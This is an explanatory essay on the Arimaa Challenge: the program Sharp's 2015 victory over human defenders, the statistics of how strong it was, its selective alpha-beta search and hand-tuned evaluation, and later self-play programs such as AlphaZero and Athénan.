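Because of the screening, the computer champion did not play in the Challenge in any year from 2011 to 2014. Sharp was champion in 2011, but Marwin played the match. Marwin won the title in *The 2012 Arimaa World Computer Championship*, but Briareus, which had come second, played the defenders. In *The 2014 Arimaa World Computer Championship*, Sharp finished ahead of Ziltoid, but Ziltoid went on to the match. The screening selected the program that did best against people, which was appropriate for a test against people, but it also kept Sharp from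 playing the defenders until 2015.

The computers also became faster, and Sharp could divide its search among several processor cores. But extra speed adds little search depth in Arimaa. Even with perfect move ordering, searching one more turn takes on average about 130 times as long, so a computer ten times faster would look only about half a turn further ahead. A program that discards most moves benefits more from extra speed. The match scores don't show how much of the improvement came from faster hardware rather than better software, but Syed believed that the 2004 machine could already have won the prize with the right program.

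The defenders could not practise against the final version of their opponent, because under the 2004 terms the organisers made the competing programs public on the site only after the match. This hardly mattered when Bomb was the challenger year after year, since the program had not changed. In 2015 the challenger was far stronger than its previous public version, though the defenders could study the records of the screening games.

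### The 2015 match

In 2014 Sharp won six and lost six of its twelve games against its two closest rivals. In 2015 it won all 13 games against the programs that finished second and third. Wu counts 18 wins and no losses for Sharp in that year's Arimaa World Computer Championship and a preliminary tournament of fast games. The championship's final rounds took place in the first half of March, and Sharp then won 28 of its 30 screening games.

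The three defenders were Mathew Brown, ranked first in the world, Jean Daligault, ranked fourth, and Lev Ruchka, ranked 13th. Brown had just won the 2015 Arimaa World Championship. Daligault had come third and had won the title six times before. Juhnke, the runner-up, did not defend that year.

Sharp won its first two games against each defender, and those six wins secured the prize. In the last round, Brown and Daligault won their games and Ruchka lost his, making the final score 7–2. The Arimaa site dates the victory to 18 April 2015.

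The program's late defeats might mean that the two stronger defenders had begun to work out how to beat it, or they might be due to chance. If two losses fall at random among nine games, both will be in the last three about one time in twelve.

### How strong was Sharp?

A score of 7–2 is less decisive than it sounds, because nine games is a small sample. If two players are evenly matched, the 512 possible sequences of results over nine games are equally likely, and a given player wins at least seven games in 46 of them, or about 9 per cent.

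The prize condition was slightly different, because Sharp had to beat each defender separately. If a program wins each game with probability *p*, its chance of winning at least two games out of three is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p)

If the three defenders are treated as equally strong, its chance of doing so against all of them is the cube of that number. They were not equally strong, but the estimate gives an idea of how demanding the test was.

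| Chance of winning each game | Lead in Elo points | Chance of winning at least 7 of 9 | Chance of beating all three defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 9% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 70 | 23% | 27% |
| 70% | 147 | 46% | 48% |
| 80% | 241 | 74% | 72% |

A program needed to win about 71 per cent of its games to have an even chance of the prize, equivalent to a lead of about 150 Elo points over the defenders. The three-defender rule therefore came closer than the original one to Syed's early demand for a program "considerably better" than the top human players, though a program of equal strength could still have won with some luck.

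Sharp's 7–2 score alone suggests a lead of about 220 rating points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 70 points weaker than the defenders to about 600 points stronger. The evidence is weaker still from its games against Brown and Daligault, the two players who best represented the human standard. Sharp won those games 4–2 overall, and an evenly matched player would do at least that well about a third of the time.

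The other results make it much less likely that Sharp was an average challenger that got lucky. It had won 28 out of 30 screening games and far outperformed every other program. But its screening opponents were not the best players in the world, and four consecutive screenings had shown that beating programs is not the same as beating people. These results are evidence that Sharp was far stronger than earlier challengers, but they are weaker evidence for any particular lead over Brown.

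Wu's own judgement was similar. He thought that Sharp had probably needed some luck to win the match, and that it was at least close to the level of the top players. It still had "a small way to go", he wrote, before it was clearly dominant over them "rather than merely competitive or favored". At the end of his paper, he counted Arimaa among the games in which computers are the strongest players, which is compatible with his other remarks because a program can be the strongest player without being far ahead. The editors of the ICGA's journal went further, in a passage that Rin and Schipper quote, and placed Arimaa among the games in which "computers outperform the best human players, just like chess". The comparison with chess was premature after only nine games.

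The answer also depends on how much time each side has. Fotland had found that Bomb's rating was about 100 points higher at 30 seconds a move than at the three minutes used in the Challenge, because hurrying hurts people's play more. In July 2015 Sharp, with some human assistance, began a postal game against the "Mob", a team that included many of the top players. Each side had a week for every move, and Wu thought the Mob was probably the favourite. Sharp won the Challenge in games short enough for a person to play in an evening, so its victory is weak evidence of how it would fare against people with unlimited time to think.

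### Few developers and few players

People held out against computers at Arimaa for eleven years. How long they held out depended as much on how many people tried to write a strong program, and how hard they tried, as on how hard the game was for computers. People often treat the eleven years as a measure of the game's difficulty alone.

Very few developers entered programs in Arimaa's computer championships. Under the 2004 rules, four programs could enter the selection tournament, but only three took part. Between them, five developers won all twelve computer championships held from 2004 to 2015. Wu, Hultgren and Barreira took the first three places in 2012, 2014 and 2015, with Nathan Blaxall as Barreira's partner in 2015.

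The matches from 2006 to 2008 are particularly weak evidence of how hard Arimaa is for machines. People won 25 of the 27 games, but against a program that its author had stopped developing. Nobody else had written a better one, though that may only show how little work anyone was putting in. The remaining evidence of human success comes from 2004, 2005 and 2009 to 2014, when people won the matches against programs under active development.

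Those later years are stronger evidence that Arimaa was hard for computers. Several developers were competing, and they could draw on published work about Arimaa and decades of experience with chess, yet the top human players still won every game played without a handicap. This amount of effort was clearly not enough. A full-time team with a large budget might have won much sooner, but none appears in the match record.

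The prize also did little to attract developers. It rose from $10,000 to $17,500 in 2006, after Syed, Mertens and Juhnke pledged more money. Mertens and Juhnke were both defenders that year, so part of the prize they were defending was their own money. Bomb remained the best program for the next two years, even though its development had been abandoned. The fund had shrunk to $11,000 by 2011, and it stood at $12,000 when Sharp made its great advance.

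Wu was not working for the money. According to Harvard SEAS's *Alumni profile*, he discovered Arimaa as a student, first entered the Challenge in 2008 and kept improving his program over the next seven years. The prize came to about $1,700 for each of those years, and by the time he won, he had a job as a programmer in New York. He told Harvard SEAS that an experiment he tried the year he won happened to bring a huge improvement. Because so few people were working on the problem, the date of the victory depended heavily on what one of them tried in his spare time.

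The pool of human players was also small, and the best of them in 2015 had known the game for at most twelve years, whereas professionals had studied chess for generations before Kasparov played Deep Blue. A larger community would probably have produced stronger players, but it might also have produced more programmers, so a more popular Arimaa could have lost to computers earlier or later than it did.

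Wu told Harvard SEAS that in five years people would know far more about the game, and that there was a "substantial chance" a human player could reach the top again. Human players had done this before, when they overtook the program Bomb in 2003. Sharp's victory showed that a program could beat leading players at the level they had reached by April 2015.

### The end of the Challenge

Syed had promised the prize to the first program that won the Challenge, so the yearly matches stopped after Sharp's victory. The computer championship ended the same year. Human defenders could at last have practised against Sharp, but they had no second match in which to regain the lead.

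In May 2015, Syed announced that he would step down as leader of the Arimaa community. Lewis (2015), in *Game Over, Arimaa?*, called the news sad and asked whether the game still had a reason to exist. Wu and several other players were already building a new website for it. The human world championship has taken place every year since, and Brown won it again in 2026.

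## How the winning program worked

Sharp, which won the prize, was the kind of program that Syed had designed Arimaa to defeat. Wu gave it the same basic design as a strong chess program, with an alpha-beta search and a hand-written position evaluation. That design is hard to apply to Arimaa because a player has thousands of moves to choose from, and because play is so slow that counting pieces often doesn't show who is ahead. Wu dealt with the first problem by finding ways to tell which moves deserved a deep search, and with the second by spending years writing and testing evaluation code.

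### The search, step by step

Sharp measures search depth in steps, so a depth of 12 covers three full turns. It chooses a move as follows.

1. It lists every legal move in the current position and ranks the list with a formula that Wu fitted to experts' games.
2. It searches to a shallow depth, starts again one step deeper, and continues until its time runs out. Each round gives the next one a better first guess.
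3. In every position it reaches, it checks whether the player to move can get a rabbit to the goal that turn. Several thousand lines of code look for the patterns that allow this, which is much faster than trying out the steps. If the opponent is threatening a goal, Sharp considers only steps close enough to help stop it.
4. Otherwise it tries the most promising moves first and searches the others less deeply.
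5. When it reaches the planned depth in the middle of a fight, it follows captures and defensive moves for up to 12 more steps.
6. It evaluates the final position and uses the result to compare the earlier moves.

Sharp also stores the results for positions it has already searched, because players can often reach the same position by taking the same steps in a different order.

The extra search in step 5 guards against a well-known flaw, which Wu explains in his thesis. A program about to lose a horse will often put a weak piece next to the trap for the opponent to capture first. The opponent still captures the horse a turn later, but the search has stopped by then, so the program scores the position as if the sacrifice had saved the horse.

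Most of these components came from chess or from earlier Arimaa programs. Fotland had introduced in Bomb the goal detection that Wu used. Zhong's *Building a Strong Arimaa-playing Program* (2005) described another alpha-beta program, whose techniques partly overcame the large branching factor. Wu's main advances in search were better ways to rank moves in the current position and to select moves deeper in the search.

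### Learning to rank moves

For his 2011 thesis, Wu adapted a method that Rémi Coulom had devised for Go. It treats each position in an expert's game as a competition between all the legal moves, which the move the expert played has won. Each move is a team of features, such as capturing a horse or leaving a piece open to capture. Every feature has a strength, and multiplying the strengths of a move's features gives the strength of the move. The probability that an expert will choose a particular move is then

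P(move *j*) = strength of move *j* / total strength of all legal moves

This is a generalised Bradley-Terry model. In the basic model, a competitor with strength γ₁ beats one with strength γ₂ with probability γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂). The Elo formula has the same form, with each player's strength equal to 10^(rating/400).

Suppose a position has only three legal moves. The strengths in this example are invented.

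| Move | Features, with their strengths | Strength of the move | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Captures a horse (30), leaves a dog open to capture (0.2) | 6 | 60% |
| B | Brings the elephant next to a trap (2), defends a cat (1.5) | 3 | 30% |
| C | Approaches a weaker enemy piece (5), consists of four unrelated steps (0.2) | 1 | 10% |

A strength above 1 makes a move more likely, and one below 1 makes it less likely. The program can rank the moves using only the products in the third column, because the total is the same for every move in the position.

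Wu set every strength to 1 at first and then revised each in turn, using the rule

new strength = times the expert's move had the feature / times the model would expect such moves to win on their other features alone

Suppose experts captured a horse 90 times in the training games, but the model would have predicted only three of those choices from the other features of the available horse captures. The strength of capturing a horse then becomes 90 divided by 3, or 30. Changing one strength affects the predictions used to calculate the others, so Wu recalculated the whole set 20 times. Most strengths settled within ten rounds.

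This method works well for moves that combine good and bad features. To get a rabbit to the goal, for example, a player may have to abandon a piece on a trap, and the model can learn that reaching the goal outweighs the loss. Wu also tried naive Bayes, a simpler method that treats the features as independent evidence. It placed the expert's move in the top 5 per cent of the list 76.5 per cent of the time, compared with 89.4 per cent for the Bradley-Terry model. The Bradley-Terry model did better even though Wu had to train it on about one six-hundredth of the data because of a shortage of computer memory.

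One feature, taken from Zhong's program, records how much the steps in a turn depend on one another. The most common kind of legal turn consists of four unrelated steps, but experts rarely play such turns. Their steps usually work together, as when one piece unfreezes another or pushes an enemy piece out of the way. A program can therefore rank a large share of the 17,000 moves low without looking ahead.

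By 2015 Wu was training the model on several thousand games by players rated at least 2100 on the Arimaa site. He tested it on 21,000 positions he had kept out of training.

| Part of the ranked list | How often it contained the expert's move |
|---|---|
| First move | 15.0% |
| First 10 moves | 44.4% |
| Top 1% | 81.0% |
| Top 5% | 94.4% |
| Top 10% | 97.5% |
| Top 20% | 99.2% |

The average position had 16,567 legal moves, so the top 1 per cent of the model's ranking still contained about 166. The model was much better at recognising moves that an expert would not play than at picking the one the expert did play. Sharp therefore searched moves ranked below the top 10 per cent one step less deeply and those below the top 20 per cent two steps less deeply.

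### What the ranking was worth

Wu tested the first version of the ranking by having variants of Sharp play each other at five seconds a move. Some variants searched only the top part of the ranked list. In a second tournament, he cut the list by the same amounts without ranking it first. The Elo ratings below are relative to a version of Sharp that had no ranking and searched every move.

| Share of moves searched | With the learned ranking | Without it |
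|---|---|---|
| All | −3 | 0 |
| 30% | +86 | −286 |
| 10% | +101 | −477 |
| 5% | +147 | −673 |

Ranking the moves without discarding any made no measurable difference, which surprised Wu. He suggested that Sharp may already have been getting most of the benefit by starting each round with the best move from the previous one. The whole gain came from skipping low-ranked moves. Wu estimated that at the strictest setting, Sharp would discard the best move about once every ten turns. The time it saved let it search the other moves deeply enough to make up for this.

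Discarding low-ranked moves without proving that they were bad made Wu's program stronger, although the technique had a poor reputation in chess. Wu warned that the gain might shrink with more time per move, and that games between versions of the same program can give misleading results. In competition, he had the program search low-ranked moves less deeply instead of skipping them.

### Finding good moves deeper in the search

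The ranking took about a tenth of a second per position, so Sharp could use it once a turn but not at every position inside the search. It was slow because it had to generate thousands of moves, play each one out on an internal board and score the results. Wu had no equally effective substitute for use inside the search until 2015.

His solution was to write routines, which he called tactical move generators, that construct promising moves directly. Some produce moves that push or pull enemy pieces that are next to a trap. Others produce moves that defend a weak trap, rescue a threatened piece, freeze an important enemy piece or bring the elephant to a useful square.

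Wu used experts' games to find out which generators he needed. In each position, Sharp made a quick five-step search to compare the expert's move with the best move from the generators. Wu examined the positions where the generators' best move was much worse, identified the most common kind of missing move and wrote a generator for it. He then adjusted the new generator until it found enough of these moves without adding too many others, and repeated the process. He did not try to reproduce every expert move, because many are quiet moves with several equally good alternatives.

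The finished generators produced about 3 per cent of the legal moves, or roughly 500 in an average position. They captured about 97 per cent of the difference in evaluation between playing the expert's move and passing. The loss averaged about 6 per cent of a rabbit's value per move, which implies that an expert's move was typically worth about two rabbits more than passing.

The 97 per cent figure depends partly on Sharp's own evaluation after a five-step search, so it is not the share of expert moves that the generators found. A slow strategic move that Sharp scored too low would not have counted as missing. The figure shows that the generators found most of the urgent moves that Sharp could identify, but it gives little information about long-term planning.

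Adding the generators raised Sharp's rating by 80 points in self-play, in which the program plays older versions of itself. This was the largest gain Wu had seen from a single change to the search in several years.

### Searching the other moves less deeply

The generators also let the program use late move reduction, a standard technique in chess programs. The program searches moves late in the list less deeply, then searches a move again at full depth if it scores better than expected. This is safer than discarding the moves, but it works only if the good moves usually come first. Wu had little success with the technique in his earlier work on Arimaa, and he knew of no other developer who had reported any.

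At each position in its search, Sharp first tries the best move from any earlier search of that position, then up to eight moves that refuted similar lines, then captures and the generators' other suggestions. It tries the remaining single steps, pushes and pulls last, and reduces the search depth by one step each time it uses one. A turn made of four unpromising steps therefore loses four steps of depth, or one full turn of look-ahead.

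Sharp needed to keep promising turns separate from poor ones that began in the same way. Most Arimaa programs searched one step at a time, with about 30 choices at each point, because listing and sorting thousands of complete turns took too long. But this kind of search has to examine all the turns with the same first step together. In Wu's example, an elephant walks from e6 to e3 and then to d3. If this walk looks promising but turns out badly, the program still has to examine every other turn that begins with the elephant's step to e5 before it can try a turn with a different first step.

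In 2014 Wu solved the problem by putting single steps and complete moves of up to four steps in the same list. Sharp could now try the elephant's whole walk at once, reject it and go on to an unrelated move. This made nine-step searches about 20 per cent faster and sped up deeper ones much more. Sharp could also search a promising four-step move at full depth while searching other turns with the same first step less deeply.

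### Judging slow positions

Even a selective search often stops before a slow attack wins anything, so Sharp's evaluation has to detect an advantage before it leads to a capture. The evaluation mostly adds up scores for different features of the position. It fills thousands of lines of code and has hundreds of numerical settings, which Wu adjusted by hand.

#### Material

The largest part of the evaluation is material, the pieces each side has left. A piece's value in Arimaa depends on which enemy pieces remain, since only relative strength matters in pushing, pulling and freezing. Sharp uses a formula called HarLog, which an anonymous member of the Arimaa forum had proposed. In the form that Wu gives in his thesis, the program calculates a score for each player and compares them:

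score = *G* (ln *r* + ln *t*) + the sum, over all pieces except rabbits, of (1 + *c*) / (*Q* + *n*)

Here *r* is the player's number of rabbits and *t* the player's total number of pieces. For each piece, *n* is the number of stronger enemy pieces, and *c* is 1 if there are none and 0 otherwise. The constants are *G* ≈ 0.631 and *Q* ≈ 1.448.

At the start of the game, losing a rabbit lowers a player's score by 0.125 under this formula. Losing a cat lowers it 1.4 times as much, a dog 2.1 times, a horse 3.6 times and a camel 6.5 times. These figures include an indirect effect, since losing a horse also makes the opponent's dogs and cats more valuable. If the players have exchanged camels, a horse is worth 5.0 rabbits, because only the enemy elephant is stronger.

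HarLog puts a lower value on the camel that Juhnke gave up as a handicap in 2007 than Bomb's fixed 11 rabbits. Wu said the formula was arbitrary and had no theoretical justification, but its values for exchanges closely matched expert players' judgement.

#### Trap control and hostages

Wu considered trap control perhaps the most important feature after material. In the version he described in 2011, the program scores each piece within four squares of a trap by multiplying a number for its strength by a number for its distance. Enemy pieces count against the total. An elephant next to the trap scores 32 × 20 = 640, and one three squares away scores 32 × 5 = 160. A horse next to the trap scores 17 × 20 = 340 if two enemy pieces are stronger.

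The program then makes various corrections and passes the total through an S-shaped curve, so extra strength counts for more near a contested trap than near a trap that one side already controls firmly.

A hostage can also be a large advantage without any change in material. Suppose Silver's elephant freezes Gold's camel next to a trap and threatens to capture it. Gold's elephant has to stay beside the trap to protect the camel. With both elephants held there, Silver's camel is the strongest piece free to move on the rest of the board, and Silver may be winning.

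Sharp evaluates a hostage based on who controls the trap, how quickly the hostage would be captured if the defender left, and whether the player holding the hostage has the strongest free piece elsewhere. It has similar code for pieces stuck on traps and for elephants that the enemy has shut in, two situations that Bomb had often evaluated incorrectly.

#### The additions of 2015

Before 2015, according to Wu, Sharp was poor at placing its pieces when there was no immediate fight. He made two large additions to correct this.

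The first was piece alignment, the idea that a piece should stand near the enemy pieces it beats most efficiently. A camel should be near enemy horses, for example, and a horse near enemy dogs. An elephant can beat a dog too, but using it that way wastes strength the player could use against a camel. Human players had long known this, but Sharp's earlier rule had captured it badly. The new rule gained nearly 80 rating points in self-play.

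The other addition penalised imbalances, which arise when a player puts too many strong pieces in one part of the board. It gained about 35 points, although Wu found that its evaluations still differed from expert opinion in some positions.

He also dealt with what players called swindles. In a hopeless position, a human player could sometimes sacrifice several pieces to start a rabbit attack. The program would happily take the pieces, although material on the far side of the board could not help stop the rabbits in time. Wu changed the evaluation so that it estimated three probabilities: *g* and *s*, the chances that goal threats would soon turn the game in favour of Gold or Silver, and *p*, Gold's chance of winning if the game went on for longer. Gold's overall chance is then

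P(Gold wins) = *g* + *p* (1 − *g* − *s*)

To use invented numbers, suppose that capturing another piece would raise Gold's *p* to 0.95 but give Silver's rabbits a 30 per cent chance of a quick win. If *g* is zero, Gold's overall chance is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 67 per cent. A safer move with *p* at 0.85 and a 5 per cent risk gives 0.85 × 0.95, or about 81 per cent. The old evaluation would tend to favour the capture, while the new one favours the safer move. The change in evaluation added about 15 points.

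#### Tuning by hand

To find faults in the evaluation, Wu limited Sharp to a four-step search and watched it play. With so little look-ahead, the program chose whichever move its evaluation scored highest, and its mistakes were often obvious. He would then change the code, try it on similar positions and test the new version in a few thousand games against older ones.

Machine learning could not yet replace this work. In his thesis, Wu compared four ways of learning an evaluation's settings automatically, training each for 2,000 games. The best stable run produced a program that won 51 of 200 games against Sharp's hand-written evaluation when both searched to the same depth. A faster-learning run reached 74 wins out of 200 before its performance collapsed. Tomáš Hřebejk later trained a strong evaluation on experts' games, but according to Wu, the strongest programs of 2015 still used hand-written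 ones.

### Where the rating points came from

The four changes for which Wu gives separate figures account for about half of Sharp's gain between the 2014 and 2015 competitions.

| Change for 2015 | Gain in self-play, in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Tactical move generators | 80 |
| Piece alignment | nearly 80 |
| Imbalances | about 35 |
| Swindles | about 15 |
| Sum of these four | about 210 |
| Total gain that year | about 400 |

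The individual gains need not add up to the total, because Wu measured each change against the version of Sharp he had at the time, and one change can make another more or less useful. For example, the move generators added 80 points immediately, but they also made late move reduction effective. Wu counted that among the biggest improvements of the year but gave no separate figure for it. He also made many smaller refinements and speed improvements. The table therefore does not show that search and evaluation contributed equally.

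The total of 400 came from games between versions of Sharp that each ran on a single processor core, so extra cores could not have contributed to it. A faster computer would have helped both versions. Better software alone therefore produced a very large improvement, at least in fast games against Sharp's earlier versions. Ratings on the Arimaa site, where Sharp played other opponents, show a smaller improvement.

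| Version of Sharp | Rating on the site at two minutes a move | Change from the previous version listed | Gain in single-core self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1513 | – | – |
| 2010 | 2035 | +522 | Not tested |
| 2011 | 1980 | −55 | Not tested |
| 2012 | 2117 | +137 | Perhaps 100–250 |
| 2014 | 2172 | +55 | About 200 |
| 2015 | 2487 | +315 | About 400 |

From 2011 to 2015, Sharp's rating rose about 500 points on the site but 700 to 850 in self-play. Self-play can exaggerate progress, because a change that exploits a weakness in the older version may be less useful against other opponents. Wu tested mostly at fast speeds, which may also have enlarged the self-play gains. The site ratings are imprecise too, as suggested by the drop in 2011, the year Sharp won its first computer championship.

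These figures do not show how much hardware contributed in total. Sharp could use several cores in competition, but Wu does not say how many rating points this added. Faster hardware is not needed to explain the jump in 2015, however. Sharp's rating on the site rose by 315 points, and its self-play gain, which did not come from extra cores, was larger than that.

### Approaches that failed

A few developers had tried methods that departed further from chess programming. In 2009 Tomáš Kozelek and Sam Miller separately applied Monte Carlo tree search, which had recently produced major advances in Go. In the basic form of this method, the program plays the game to the end many times from the current position, using largely random moves, and then concentrates on the first moves that led to the most wins. The method needs no hand-written evaluation, so it seemed to avoid one of the two obstacles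 in Arimaa.

Using random games to evaluate positions worked poorly. According to Wu, random games could make an extra rabbit seem more valuable than the elephant, because a player with more rabbits is more likely to reach the goal by chance. Miller's basic version was barely better than choosing moves at random. Kozelek cut the random games short and used a conventional evaluation at the end, but his program was still relatively weak.

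Wu explained that Arimaa players often need a piece to stay where it is. An elephant may be guarding a trap, or a line of rabbits may be blocking the way to the goal. Random play soon moves these pieces and destroys the advantage the program is meant to measure. The slow, stable positions that helped people plan ahead therefore did not help a method that relied on random moves.

Gerhard Trippen tried something closer to Syed's idea of human play. His program recognised patterns, formed plans and examined as few as five moves in each position. Using a plan based on one kind of long-term threat in the opening, it beat several weaker programs. But a programmer had to write every plan by hand, and Wu thought many later positions needed a broad search for tactics.

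These failures help explain why developers stayed with alpha-beta search, but they are weak evidence that Arimaa required a chess-style program. Three researchers had tried the alternatives, while the alpha-beta programs benefited from decades of work on chess and several years of competition in Arimaa. None of the three used neural networks trained by self-play.

### Syed's forecast

Syed had forecast that look-ahead alone would not win before 2020. If "look-ahead alone" includes programs like Deep Blue, he was wrong by almost five years, because Sharp, like them, combined look-ahead with a hand-built evaluation.

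The learned move ranking could help defend the forecast. Syed had allowed for an earlier victory if advances in artificial intelligence brought programs closer to the way people play, and the ranking had learned from the moves of human experts. It added a modest 140 points or so in Wu's 2011 tests, but that may have been enough to decide the date of the win. A rough calculation assumes that it added as much in 2015 and that Sharp's real lead over the defenders was 220 points, as its 7–2 score suggests. Without the ranking, the lead would have been 80 points, and Sharp's chance of beating all three defenders would have fallen from about 67 to 30 per cent.

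This defence of the forecast fails. The ranking guided a look-ahead program's search but did not replace the search or the evaluation. Sharp had used the ranking since 2011 without gaining a decisive lead over the other programs. Much of the jump in 2015 came from move generators and evaluation terms that Wu wrote by hand. He also reported that Sharp gained more than 600 points in total over the last two years. At that pace, the 140 points from the ranking amounted to about half a year of progress. Without the ranking, Sharp would probably have needed another year or two to win, which would still have been before 2020.

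Sharp succeeded because it could search most moves less deeply without losing much. Syed was right that no program would win by examining every move to a useful depth, but he wrongly assumed that the look-ahead approach could not become selective enough. Fotland had been closer in his paper on Bomb, where he wrote that a strong Arimaa program would need an accurate evaluation of strategy and "a deep selective search". Wu predicted in 2011 that steady improvements would close the gap with the best human players in one or two decades, but he closed it in four years.

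### Did the victory need a new kind of program?

Syed had also hoped the prize would "shift the focus away from the standard look ahead approach", as he wrote on the Arimaa site. Sharp won without such a shift. Wu's paper describes several new techniques that earlier Arimaa programs lacked, but he used them to improve an alpha-beta search, which is a standard look-ahead method. He overcame the huge number of possible moves, the feature meant to make Arimaa hard for machines, with a filter learned from human games, hand-written rules and a great deal of testing. By the standard Syed had applied to Deep Blue, Sharp's win was no better evidence of real intelligence than Deep Blue's.

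People also learn to ignore most moves. Harvard SEAS, in its profile of Wu, likens Sharp's focus on promising moves to the way human players concentrate on the most important tactics. Both Sharp and a strong player can dismiss most of the 17,000 legal moves because they recognise patterns, and Sharp's ranking learned some of those patterns from experts' choices.

But the resemblance to human play is limited. The best players may consider only two or three moves on a turn, whereas Sharp's generators propose about 500. Sharp also searches the other 97 per cent of legal moves, though to a reduced depth, in case one turns out to be good. People also choose moves to suit a long-term plan, but Sharp has no component that forms one. It selects moves that lead to positions its evaluation scores highly, so its long-term direction depends on those scores.

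Another problem with the reply is that many chess programs also concentrated on promising moves. Chess programs had used move ordering for decades, and late move reduction was already a key part of many strong ones. If concentrating on promising moves made a program human-like in the sense Syed meant, many of the chess programs he hoped to move beyond would be human-like too, and he could no longer use Arimaa to separate calculation from the kind of intelligence people have.

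Much of what made Sharp selective came from people. Wu used experts' games as data for the move ranking and as a guide in designing the generators. A forum member supplied the material formula, and human players had understood piece alignment long before Wu wrote a good version of it. Fotland had none of this when he started Bomb in 2003, because the game had no experts yet. People stayed ahead of programs by discovering how to play Arimaa well, but they played on a public site, and the records of their games later helped Wu build the program that beat them.

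## Self-taught programs and what a beaten game still measures

In 2015 a strong Arimaa program still needed thousands of lines of hand-written evaluation code. Wu had tried having programs learn their evaluation, but they played worse. Eight years later, a program that started with only the rules won a computer tournament at Arimaa and at 15 other games. Its central idea was to learn from games against itself, which DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, had made famous.

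### AlphaZero's loop

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network estimates how the game will end (the value) and gives each move a probability (the policy). At first both are little better than guesses. Training then repeats three stages.

1. **Search.** The program follows promising lines from the current position many times. At each point it favours moves that have led to good values so far, with a bonus for moves that the policy recommends and the search has rarely tried.
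2. **Self-play.** It plays moves that the search chose often, for both sides, until the game ends.
3. **Learning.** It adjusts the network so that the value comes closer to the actual result and the policy comes closer to the choices the search made.

The search usually picks better moves than the policy would alone, so the network has a stronger player to imitate. A better network then makes the next search stronger.

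This search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which had failed at Arimaa in 2009 because random games were a poor guide to slow positions. AlphaZero replaces the random games with a network's estimate of each position's value, and a network can learn that an elephant is valuable where it guards a trap.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and drew the rest. Syed had complained that Deep Blue merely out-calculated Kasparov, but AlphaZero won while examining only about 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million. It did, however, need about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate its training games.

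A policy is awkward to design for Arimaa. If each complete turn counts as one move, the network needs an output for every turn that could ever be legal, far more than the 17,000 available in an average position. A programmer can avoid this by having the network choose one step at a time, or by not using a policy.

### Athénan and the Descent search

Quentin Cohen-Solal, a researcher at Université Paris Dauphine, built Athénan, a program whose network estimates only the values of positions. Its search algorithm, Unbounded Minimax, comes from a paper that Richard Korf and David Chickering published in 1996, six years before Arimaa's release.

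Unbounded Minimax extends whichever line currently looks best instead of searching to a set depth. If the network gives three possible moves the values 4, 3 and −1, where higher is better for the program, the search extends the line that starts with the move valued at 4.

1. The program extends the first move by evaluating the position after each reply. The opponent's best reply leads to a position worth 2, so the first move's value falls from 4 to 2.
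2. The second move, at 3, is now the best, and the program extends it. Its value falls to 1.
3. The first move leads again. The program returns to it and extends the line that begins with the opponent's best reply.

The program keeps searching until its time runs out, and it doesn't look beyond the third move unless the other two both fall below −1. In matches, it then plays the move it selected most often during the search. This is safer than playing the move with the highest value, which may depend on a single optimistic estimate.

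For training, Cohen-Solal changed the search to follow the best line to the end of the game before going back to the start, and called this version Descent. A finished game has a definite result, whereas an untrained network's estimates are nearly worthless, so Descent quickly gives the early positions some reliable information. The program also tracks which positions it has solved by attaching two labels to each position, one for the final result if known and one for whether the position's value is exact (*Minibal*, 2026).

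The two programs also learn from different data. *Minimax Strikes Back* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2021) compared Descent with Polygames, a program that copies AlphaZero's approach. Polygames learns from the positions that occur in its games and pairs each with the final result. If a player builds a winning position and then blunders, the player's good positions go into the training data as losses. Descent learns from every position in its search tree and pairs each with the value the search found for it. It therefore gets far more data from each game, and one late blunder does less damage. It can also distinguish quick wins from slow ones, while Polygames records only a win, draw or loss.

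In one experiment, Descent and Polygames trained for six days with equal hardware on 8×8 Othello and on Breakthrough, a game that, like Arimaa, a player wins by getting one piece to the far side. Descent won all 400 matches in each game against the fully trained Polygames network, even when it used its own network from the first day.

A second experiment gave Polygames a large advantage in hardware. Its networks had finished first or second in a 2020 tournament, after training for five to seven days on 100 to 300 graphics processors. Descent's networks had trained for 30 days on about a quarter of one processor, or about 7.5 processor-days, compared with at least 500 for Polygames. The table gives Descent's share of wins over 600 games, with draws in brackets.

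| Descent's time per move | Breakthrough | Othello 8×8 | Othello 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 66% | 97% (2%) | 98% (1%) |
| 5 seconds | 46% | 94% (4%) | 79% (2%) |
| 15 seconds | 35% | 71% (17%) | 71% (3%) |

Descent's advantage shrank as the time per move increased, and it disappeared at Breakthrough. For Arimaa, the more important result is that training took little computing power, since hardly anyone working on the game had DeepMind's resources. One researcher with part of a graphics processor could now try a game that Wu had worked on in his spare time for seven years.

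### Athénan at Arimaa

Athénan won the Arimaa event at the 2023 Computer Olympiad, a regular tournament for game-playing programs. The win is weak evidence of Athénan's strength because it faced only one opponent, Katsuki Ohto's Asura, which used a single neural network for all its games (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2023, *ATHÉNAN Wins Sixteen Gold Medals at the Computer Olympiad*). Asura was also the only other entrant in 11 of the other 15 events that Athénan won.

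*Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (Cohen-Solal, 2026) provides better evidence, reporting that Athénan surpasses the state of the art at Arimaa, Hex and Othello without any game-specific knowledge. Sharp reached roughly the level of the best human players in 2015, so a program that surpasses the best earlier programs is probably at least that strong. But Athénan has no record against people comparable to Sharp's nine Challenge games, and the Arimaa screenings showed that the best program against other programs may not be the best against people.

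Athénan's result nevertheless counts more heavily than Sharp's against the idea that Arimaa's rules are inherently hard for machines. After Sharp's victory, a defender of Syed could still say that much of the program's strength came from people, who supplied the games it learned from and the ideas in its evaluation. Athénan needed neither human games nor human guidance about, for example, the importance of a hostage or the value of a camel. Its general method coped with rules that allow 17,000 moves a turn and make captures rare.

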